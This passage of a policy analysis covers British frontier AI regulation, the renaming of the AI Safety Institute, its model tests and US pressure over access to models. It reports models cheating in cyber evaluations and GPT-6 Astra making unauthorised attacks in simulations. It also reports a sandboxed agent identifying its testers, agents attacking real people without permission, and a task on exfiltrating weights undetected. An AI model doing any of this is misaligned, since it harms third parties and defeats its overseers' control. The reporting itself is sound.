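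The Ada Lovelace Institute had already criticised the announcement of 12 October. Nuala Polo, who leads its work on British policy, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and warned that the duty to report might fall on the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, rather than on the companies that built the AI.

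The clause tabled a week later partly answered her first point, since it would add a new power to demand information. Her last objection is the most serious. An operator can report only what it notices, and it may know very little about how the model works. According to Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, one of OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal, and this took months to detect and disclose. Miller adds that companies would report near misses only voluntarily, although these are often the best warning of a worse accident.

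Even on Smith's broad reading, the Cyber Bill would regulate AI through its effects on essential services. Labour's original plan was to test a model because it was powerful, regardless of who later used it. A model that helped someone design a biological weapon might never be connected to an energy company's network, so the Institute would still need the developer's cooperation to examine it.

### The case for waiting

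The best argument against an early British law is that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, as the business committee acknowledged. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a developer may decide that the British market is not worth the effort of meeting them.

Smith stresses this danger, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Late access can itself be harmful, because defenders increasingly use the newest models to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

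The figures only partly support her. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its 7%. The EU's AI law is far broader than the one Labour planned, yet the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher. A short bill on testing would probably have delayed few models, unless the Institute was slow to finish its work.

Another argument is that existing regulators can deal with most harms, and that Parliament should legislate only where they cannot. The Commons technology committee broadly took this view in May 2024. Its chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the necessary powers, Computer Weekly reported. By November 2026 the business committee had found such gaps in regulators' powers, so anyone who accepted Clark's argument in 2024 has good reason to support a law now.

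An early law written with the help of today's leading developers might also have given them an advantage over smaller rivals. In early 2024 a Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which powerful firms shape rules to suit themselves, according to SCL. The committee also thought that British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of safety and should do more to promote AI's opportunities. A duty limited to the few most powerful models, however, would mostly spare small companies, and the voluntary system already gives large developers a great deal of influence over how the state tests them.

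Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made the usual business case in October 2026, when she warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". That objection applies less clearly to a bill that would mainly have required developers to do what they had already said they would do.

The government's latest argument, that countries should agree first, is stronger. Common standards would spare developers conflicting national tests and make it harder for them to avoid the strictest country. But international agreements usually need national laws to bind companies, so Britain will probably have to write its frontier AI bill anyway. Waiting for an agreement also lets the least willing government decide when that happens.

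## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute: what changed and what did not

On 14 February 2025, days after an AI summit in Paris, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI under either name), a change that needed no legislation. He said its work would stay the same, while critics saw a retreat from safety. The Institute's staffing and research mostly support his claim. The main exception is bias, which the Institute had planned in 2023 to study but dropped when it was renamed.

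### Kyle's reasons

Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that AI would end a decade of slow growth. The day before, he had told Axios that AI was "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress".

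But the minister told an audience of defence officials that the safeguards on current models were not good enough, and that every model the Institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that got round them. Losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", he said, and "must be avoided at all costs". He would have had little reason to tell them this if he had stopped believing in these dangers.

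Kyle argued that testing would help growth, because businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. He also reassured developers that the tests were "not a barrier to market access".

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the press release for the speech, calls the announcement a "reset" but quotes Kyle as saying that the Institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle's written statement to Parliament said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

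The two names differ less than they seem to, because ministers had changed what they meant by "security". The government's 2023 paper founding the institute defined AI safety as understanding and preventing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological and economic harm. AI security meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, for example from someone trying to steal a model. Kyle now used "security" to mean protecting the country from AI, which includes work that would have counted as safety in 2023, such as finding out whether a model can help make a chemical weapon.

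### The old remit and the new one

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons; cyber-attacks | Priority | Priority, with closer defence and security ties |
| Loss of control | Priority | Priority |
| Strength of models' safeguards | Priority | Still part of the research |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of a priority on effects on society | Dropped |
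| Manipulation and other effects on society | Priority | Missing from Kyle's speech, but still part of the research |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | New criminal misuse team with the Home Office |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Ruled out |

Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, in a letter that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. Neither directly replaces the founding paper's plan for government scientists to test frontier models for biased answers.

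The founding paper does not mention freedom of speech, so Kyle was ruling out a task the Institute had never had. That makes more sense as a message to people who suspected AI safety bodies of censorship than as a change to the remit.

The defence ties were partly new. The Institute had always intended to draw on defence and intelligence specialists, but Kyle now named the partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's research body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dstl would help assess whether frontier models' scientific abilities could also serve military or hostile purposes.

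The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes one of the team's methods. Researchers wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from auditors, and gave many versions of them to different models. Another AI model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The tests used only text and gave the model one chance to answer, so they are weak evidence of what a persistent criminal could get from a model.

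### Did the work stay the same?

#### Budget

The Institute kept its funding at first. In April 2025 DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025-26, calling this "continued investment". The June spending review provided £240 million over the following four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that this came out of £2 billion to carry out the Action Plan, so ministers were now paying for safety research as part of a growth programme.

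The £240 million averages £60 million a year over four years, 9% less than in 2025-26 even before inflation. DSIT said in a footnote to its plans to 2029-30 that the money was to "maintain current operations". The government supported the Institute but did not expand it, although Clifford had asked for both. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, by 13% and to more than double that of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Clifford had chaired.

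These figures fit poorly with the press release's description of a "revitalised" Institute, but are consistent with Kyle's claim that its work would not change. They don't show whether Labour kept the Conservatives' promise to maintain funding at its 2024-25 level, because the founding paper gives no amount for that year. Ministers announced an extra £120 million in October 2026.

#### Staff

AISI said its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, according to AISI's *About*. Some of this growth in staff may have come before the renaming, but the new name did not lead to a smaller team. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that the choice of a former head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for the post seemed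 to confirm the focus on national security.

#### Research agenda

The agenda the Institute published three months after Kyle's speech has six main subjects: cyber misuse, science that could help make weapons, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two cover how AI affects society as it spreads and how it might manipulate people. Bias is not on the list, but the Institute kept much more of its older work on society than Kyle's speech suggested.

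The institute was also studying loss of control. Researchers built 50 tasks to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. In one task, the system had to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) while doing a legitimate job, without another AI model detecting it.

#### Publications

AISI's blog lists 23 posts from the year before the renaming and 33 from the year after. Posts range from major studies to short notices, so their subjects matter more than their number. No title or summary from either year mentions bias or discrimination. This supports Hogarth, because although the founding paper mentioned bias, the Institute had apparently published little about it even under its old name.

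The Institute's work on people and society continued. In September 2025 it published research on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also describes a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. Later posts covered AI systems that flatter their users and AI's effect on productivity at work. Posts on controlling AI agents also became more common. By February 2026, a grant programme for research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) had £27 million from the Institute and its partners.

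The pace of testing barely changed. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024) reports that the Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30. The Institute followed Kyle's instruction to examine models from any country. In 2026 it found that two openly available Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

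Outsiders can check only part of this record. The Institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, had explained a year earlier that this was because the results often contain sensitive material. The trends report of December 2025 was the Institute's first broad public account of its results. In it, AISI reported that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

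### A simulated attack on a company

The Institute's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. To steal data from a protected internal database, the attacker must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords and move from one machine to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so that testers can score partial progress. In the original set-up, the model worked as an agent with standard hacking software. It reasoned about what to do, ran a command and read the result, then repeated the process.

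In April 2026 the Institute ran this test on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic. It estimated that the test would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

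With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% at the usual 95% confidence level. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the true rate were 30% and attempts were independent, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

The simulation was also easier than most real attacks. The testers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the system, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether well-defended networks would be at risk. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office computers before reaching that equipment.

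The result was useful because Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own model. It had called Mythos so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to protect critical software, and sceptics suspected it was exaggerating, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. The Institute could put Mythos through the same test as rival models, and it confirmed a real advance while setting limits on what that advance meant. Anthropic's lead was short, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the Institute's simulations.

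Ministers used the finding to press companies to improve their defences. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Dan Jarvis cited the Institute's test of Mythos. The week before, he and the technology secretary had written an open letter to business leaders about AI-driven cyber threats. Jarvis also announced a Cyber Resilience Pledge to recognise companies that had taken steps to protect themselves, according to techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there's no excuse for failing to address cyber risk*. The Institute's own, more basic advice was to install updates, control who has access and keep good logs.

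The test soon became too easy. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that a newer version of Mythos completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts in May. The Institute planned harder simulations with active defenders. In July it disclosed that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber ability. Testers therefore have to read through what a model did before they can trust its score.

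### The American counterpart

The Institute has much more money than the American government's equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, put the American budget at $10 million a year and the British one at about £66 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British budget would be more than eight times the American one, or nearly eight times using DSIT's planned £60 million.

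The comparison probably understates what Washington can do. The American government can also test AI under military rules, and the leading developers are under its jurisdiction. A larger budget pays for researchers and computers but does not secure access to models, as the 2026 dispute over American models showed. The two institutes still cooperate. They tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

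### Criticisms and replies

The AI Now Institute, which had warned at Bletchley about the power of large developers, objected to the closer defence ties. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), noted that AI companies were starting to supply frontier models for national security work. These models have cyber weaknesses, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

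The Institute can answer part of this criticism well. It has never certified models as safe, and ministers described the work with Dstl as research into what models can do, not as approval for the armed forces to use them. Her point about independence is harder to answer. Kyle announced the memorandum with Anthropic in the same press release as the Institute's new name, and the Institute later formed research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models it might need to criticise.

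It has published unwelcome results despite those relationships. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But since many results stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether the published ones are typical.

Other critics focused on the narrower scope. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the technology site The Register summed up the new policy as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", so long as nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* argued that "safety" had also covered misinformation and effects on society. The critics were right about bias, but the Institute's later studies of voters and persuasion are a fairly good answer to their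 concerns about misinformation and society, although nobody could have known this in February 2025.

The Institute's own safety record came into question in 2026. In April it reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model) had worked out the Institute's name and a human operator's identity. Later that year, during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The Institute, which advises companies on controlling AI, had failed to contain the models it was testing. It was right to disclose the incident. It also investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued one of the attacks, and tightened its own security.

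By October 2026 some were asking whether testing without legal powers was enough. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the political magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the Institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Its purpose, according to its founding paper, was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI. It has done this well, because ministers learned quickly and from their own scientists what Mythos could do. But the people calling for regulation wanted someone who could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and the Institute never had that power.

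The Commons business committee proposed giving that job to a new, separate regulator with legal powers to pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the Institute would supply the evidence. The division makes sense, because companies may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. It would also partly answer Khlaaf's objection, since the regulator would not need to be the developers' research partner.

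The government had resisted giving such powers to the Institute. When a peer asked about it in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd repeated the government's preference for existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament. In August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if necessary, but did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. He called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique".

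Within weeks that access was in doubt. Narayan was more cautious when he announced in October that the Institute was testing the latest models again. He said a country that relied on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

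## Alignment with Washington

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, a week after ministers published the Action Plan. His administration saw foreign regulation of AI as a threat to American companies, which made most of the models Britain wanted to use and test. Washington therefore had reasons to influence British policy and several ways to do so. There is strong public evidence that it applied pressure over trade and access to models, but much weaker evidence that Labour changed its AI policy to please Trump.

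### How American preferences could reach British policy

| Route | How it could work | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and tariffs | The White House threatens tariffs, or holds back an agreement, until Britain changes a tax or a rule | A stated American condition, followed by a British concession |
| Investment | An American company makes a data centre depend on British rules | Ministers dropping a rule after a large investor objects to it |
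| Models and chips | Washington restricts who may use or test American technology | British users or testers losing access after an American order |
| Security ties | Ministers avoid disputes that might harm defence and intelligence cooperation | British priorities changing soon after American ones, with officials citing the partnership |

A government can also make concessions before anyone asks for them. Ministers who expect a tariff threat may delay a bill, which leaves almost no public trace. Labour's first delay to the frontier AI bill, reportedly to stay in line with Trump, may be an example.

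The United States threatened tariffs over British technology policy before Labour took office. Britain charges a digital services tax of 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, recounts that Trump's first administration threatened retaliation in 2020, arguing that the tax discriminated against firms such as Google and Amazon. In February 2025 his second administration warned that it would investigate such taxes and regulations worldwide and respond with tariffs. Starmer's government almost cut the tax in return for lower tariffs, but kept it.

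Investment gives Washington less direct control, because companies have their own reasons to invest or withdraw. Microsoft withdrew from Loughton after delays in connecting the site to the grid, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). A friendlier policy towards the White House would not have prevented those delays.

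The security partnership was already close when Trump returned to office. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* records a 2024 agreement for the two countries' institutes to develop tests together and exchange staff. The institutes later looked together for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. According to the AI Security Institute, both companies provided "in-depth model access", including unpublished tools and details of safeguards. The access this arrangement gave British scientists was a good reason for ministers to protect it.

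### The Paris declaration

France hosted the third summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* noted that Starmer did not attend and that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, represented Britain in his place. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's closing Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet.

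The text, which the Canadian Prime Minister's office published with a list of signatories, has six priorities, including wider access to AI in poorer countries, avoiding market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. It announces a platform for AI projects in the public interest and welcomes an observatory to study AI's energy use. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it creates no binding duties.

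The statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which broadly means disinformation. The statement does not mention weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, or the shared risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul to work out in time for this summit.

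The Canadian list contains 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. France, Germany, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia signed. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* later counted 61 countries, consistent with a French statement that others might add their names after the summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and Britain and the United States were by far the most prominent of those missing from the list.

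#### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke on the second day of the summit, during his first foreign trip in office. He told delegates that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that he would talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

Vance said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and should create jobs for American workers. Responding to reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, he said that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were European Union laws on online content and data protection. The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*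 highlighted his remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, while the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat nearby. Soon afterwards, news came that Britain and the United States would not sign the summit declaration, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

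#### Britain's explanation

No 10 said that day that Britain had not signed the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A spokesman denied that Britain had followed the Americans, saying, "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest". Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", the Irish Examiner reported.

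Ministers kept to this account but added little. On the day of the refusal, junior technology minister Feryal Clark told MLex, a regulatory news service, that there were parts of the agreement "we didn't quite agree with". In March she told Parliament that Britain had worked hard for wording that balanced opportunity with security but could not agree on every part (Parallel Parliament). That July, another minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same two reasons as No 10 in a letter to a peer.

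In April a Liberal Democrat peer, Baroness Kramer, asked which words the government wanted removed. Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with "the precise details", then praised the Institute (Parallel Parliament's *AI: Cross-sector Legislation*, 2025). On the day Britain refused to sign the declaration, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

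Britain did sign other agreements in Paris. It joined a coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity.

### Did Britain follow America?

The timing of the refusal made people suspicious. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, which would hit British exporters, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. A government trying to stay on good terms with Trump had an obvious reason not to back a declaration that his vice-president had come to Paris to oppose. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

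No 10's claim that it did not know the American position is also hard to take literally, because the press was already reporting that Washington disliked the wording, and British officials had worked with the French on the text throughout. The spokesperson may have meant only that nobody had formally told Britain why the United States would not sign.

But the two governments objected to nearly opposite things. Vance thought international discussions of AI were too preoccupied with risk, whereas No 10 said the declaration contained too little about it. The text supports No 10 on this point, since it contains almost nothing about the dangers that the Bletchley summit was called to discuss.

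Britain's decision to join the coalition for sustainable AI is also evidence that it was not simply copying Washington. American officials had reportedly objected to words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". If Britain had refused the declaration to please them, joining a coalition with "sustainable" in its name would have been odd.

Vance's speech probably did not cause Britain's objections. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that all EU member states had endorsed the declaration by the evening of 6 February, five days before the speech. The text was largely settled by then, so negotiators must already have known what they disliked. This does not rule out earlier private pressure from American officials.

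The main weakness in the government's case is that signing would have done it so little harm. The declaration praised the Bletchley process and did not stop anyone from doing more on security. South Korea, which had co-hosted the previous summit with Britain, signed it, as did Canada and Japan. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had been proud of, was also vague about governance. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that by refusing to sign, the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

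Britain probably found the text weak, but governments often sign non-binding statements that disappoint them. The American refusal made it easier for Britain to refuse, since it would otherwise have been the only G7 country to do so. Ministers have not helped their case by keeping the negotiating drafts private, because the drafts could show how much each consideration mattered. The government's account would be much more convincing if British officials had pressed for passages on national security for weeks, but the critics would be right if officials were content with the text until they learned that Washington would reject it.

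### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Seven months later the two governments signed an agreement that suited Washington much better. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on the Technology Prosperity Deal is dated 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, where Trump was finishing his state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology.

The AI part is mostly about research, infrastructure and trade. The two governments intended to:

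- run joint research programmes on AI for biotechnology, medicine and fusion energy, and share computing time between their public networks
- develop models for space missions through NASA and the UK Space Agency
- advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and help people adopt British and American technology
- promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models" from both countries
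- deepen the partnership between the Institute and its American counterpart

The last item covered standards, the measurement of models' abilities and exchanges of staff. The 2024 agreement between the two institutes was about the "science of AI safety", and its stated purpose was to develop tests for the most advanced models. The new memorandum described a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". Its section on AI never uses the word "safety", though its section on nuclear power does. The White House said in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

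Much of the technical work could go on as before, because measuring what a model can do is useful whether officials call it safety or security. The change of language mattered more for policy, because a British minister who wanted to make testing compulsory would now have to explain why that was "pro-innovation".

The memorandum did not oblige Britain to abandon the frontier AI bill, since it is not legally binding. It also commits neither side to spend money. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) called it "relatively light on detail" and noted that it does not require either government to change particular laws, policies or trade rules. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought it could still shape how British law developed. It cannot explain the first two delays to the bill, which had both happened by June 2025, before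 the memorandum was signed.

The memorandum was to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement that the two countries had reached in May 2025. By accepting this condition, Britain gave Washington considerable leverage, because cooperation on AI now depended on negotiations about other goods.

### Suspension and partial revival

The United States used that condition within three months. In December 2025 Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the technology deal could resume (TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*). Because the memorandum was not yet fully in operation, the United States could suspend work on it without the written notice and period of up to 180 days required to end it.

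Kyle, by then business secretary, had been in Washington the previous week for trade talks. The British government said it wanted to resume work on the partnership "as quickly as possible".

The Financial Times, as cited by TRT World, reported that American officials were frustrated that Britain would not remove "non-tariff barriers", such as its rules for food and industrial goods. Britain had agreed to let in 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year without tariffs but had not promised to accept American food standards, according to a summary of a later Financial Times report by the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Kirkwood also reports two demands about technology, concerning the digital services tax and Britain's online safety rules.

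None of these publicly reported demands concerned testing frontier models. Washington was withholding AI cooperation to win concessions on beef, taxes and social media. The suspension therefore clearly shows trade pressure, but it is weak evidence that the pressure was aimed at the frontier AI bill. It may have discouraged the bill anyway, because ministers were already in a dispute over two sets of rules for American technology companies and had good reason to avoid another dispute.

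Talks restarted cautiously early in 2026. Varun Chandra, Starmer's envoy on trade and investment, met the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at Davos in January, and they agreed to resume work on nuclear energy. British officials also discussed technology with Kratsios. On 25 February CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* carried a Reuters report of the news, which Reuters could not verify. The deal's sections on AI and quantum computing remained stalled, according to RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying the same Financial Times article.

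The deal was still only partly revived in late October 2026, when Kirkwood reported that efforts to agree on the digital services tax and online safety had stalled. Trump had meanwhile threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes, and his administration insisted that this was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In August Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax. According to Kirkwood, Politico reported that Britain did not plan simply to scrap the tax but would replace it with "a global solution" once one existed. This is the best example of an American threat changing what British ministers said about a technology policy, although the tax itself had survived.

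The suspension harmed technical cooperation less than the diplomatic language suggested. The British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026, when the Tech Prosperity Deal's AI provisions appear to have been stalled. Their partnership predated the deal and did not depend on it.

Kyle also sought an alternative to the American technology partnership, or at least a supplement, having seen how easily it could be halted. In June 2026 he suggested that Britain and the EU explore a similar partnership, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026).

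### The dispute over access to American models

Until the summer of 2026, American companies were generous to the Institute. When Anthropic introduced Mythos that spring, the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute published its results six days after the announcement.

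The American government began to tighten its control over AI models in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes two measures. On 2 June, an executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which the government would examine new models that met a classified threshold before any other partner did. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest.

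Lutnick's order showed that Washington could cut off its allies' access to a model overnight. The order covered all foreigners, including the British, despite Britain's close relationship with the United States. American officials said they worried that adversaries might exploit a security flaw.

#### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the Institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from British testers before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related worry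 in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He stressed that the Institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

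De Zoete's argument was partly reasonable. A testing body does not need to examine every update, and missing Mythos 5.1 did little harm if it was only slightly more capable than its predecessor. But the Institute could not judge the size of the improvement before release without seeing the model. The letter also did not address what would happen if a developer withheld a much more capable model.

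#### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the American government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributed Politico's report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. It had done this with "every new frontier model", the official said, "because they're American companies".

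In principle, the request for American testers to go first only delayed the Institute's work, but a delay can be as bad as a refusal. Developers often finish a model shortly before they release it, so a long American review would leave the British testers a few days or no time at all.

The request may not explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said just that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the date of the request is not public. The official also described a policy covering every new model, which is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra, or the White House made its request after the British test.

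Ministers confirmed very little in public. In January, Narayan told Parliament that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models the Institute was testing, according to Parallel Parliament. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that an unnamed British official confirmed the American request to Bloomberg in September. The government's official statement did not mention the request, but said the Institute "continues to work closely" with the American government and both companies. Officials played down the likely effect.

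This caution made diplomatic sense, because a public complaint might have made a temporary restriction permanent. It also meant Parliament learned about a serious problem in British safety testing from newspapers and a letter about one model.

#### Access in October

On 12 October Narayan announced that the Institute was again testing new frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so its cooperation is weak evidence that the White House had withdrawn its request. Narayan did not present the access as permanent.

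A British testing law might not have prevented the dispute. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to request access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, which RUSI contrasts with the secret threshold in the American order. Yet in September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. ENISA does not hold those powers, so this was not a proper test of them, but it suggests that Anthropic was treating Europeans in general differently from Americans, regardless of their laws.

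Of the ways Washington could influence Britain, dependence on American models has the clearest evidence. When the American government acted, foreigners lost access to them. This happened after most of Labour's shift towards growth, so it shows how vulnerable Britain had become but cannot explain why its policy changed in 2024 and 2025.

### Which British choices fit the explanation

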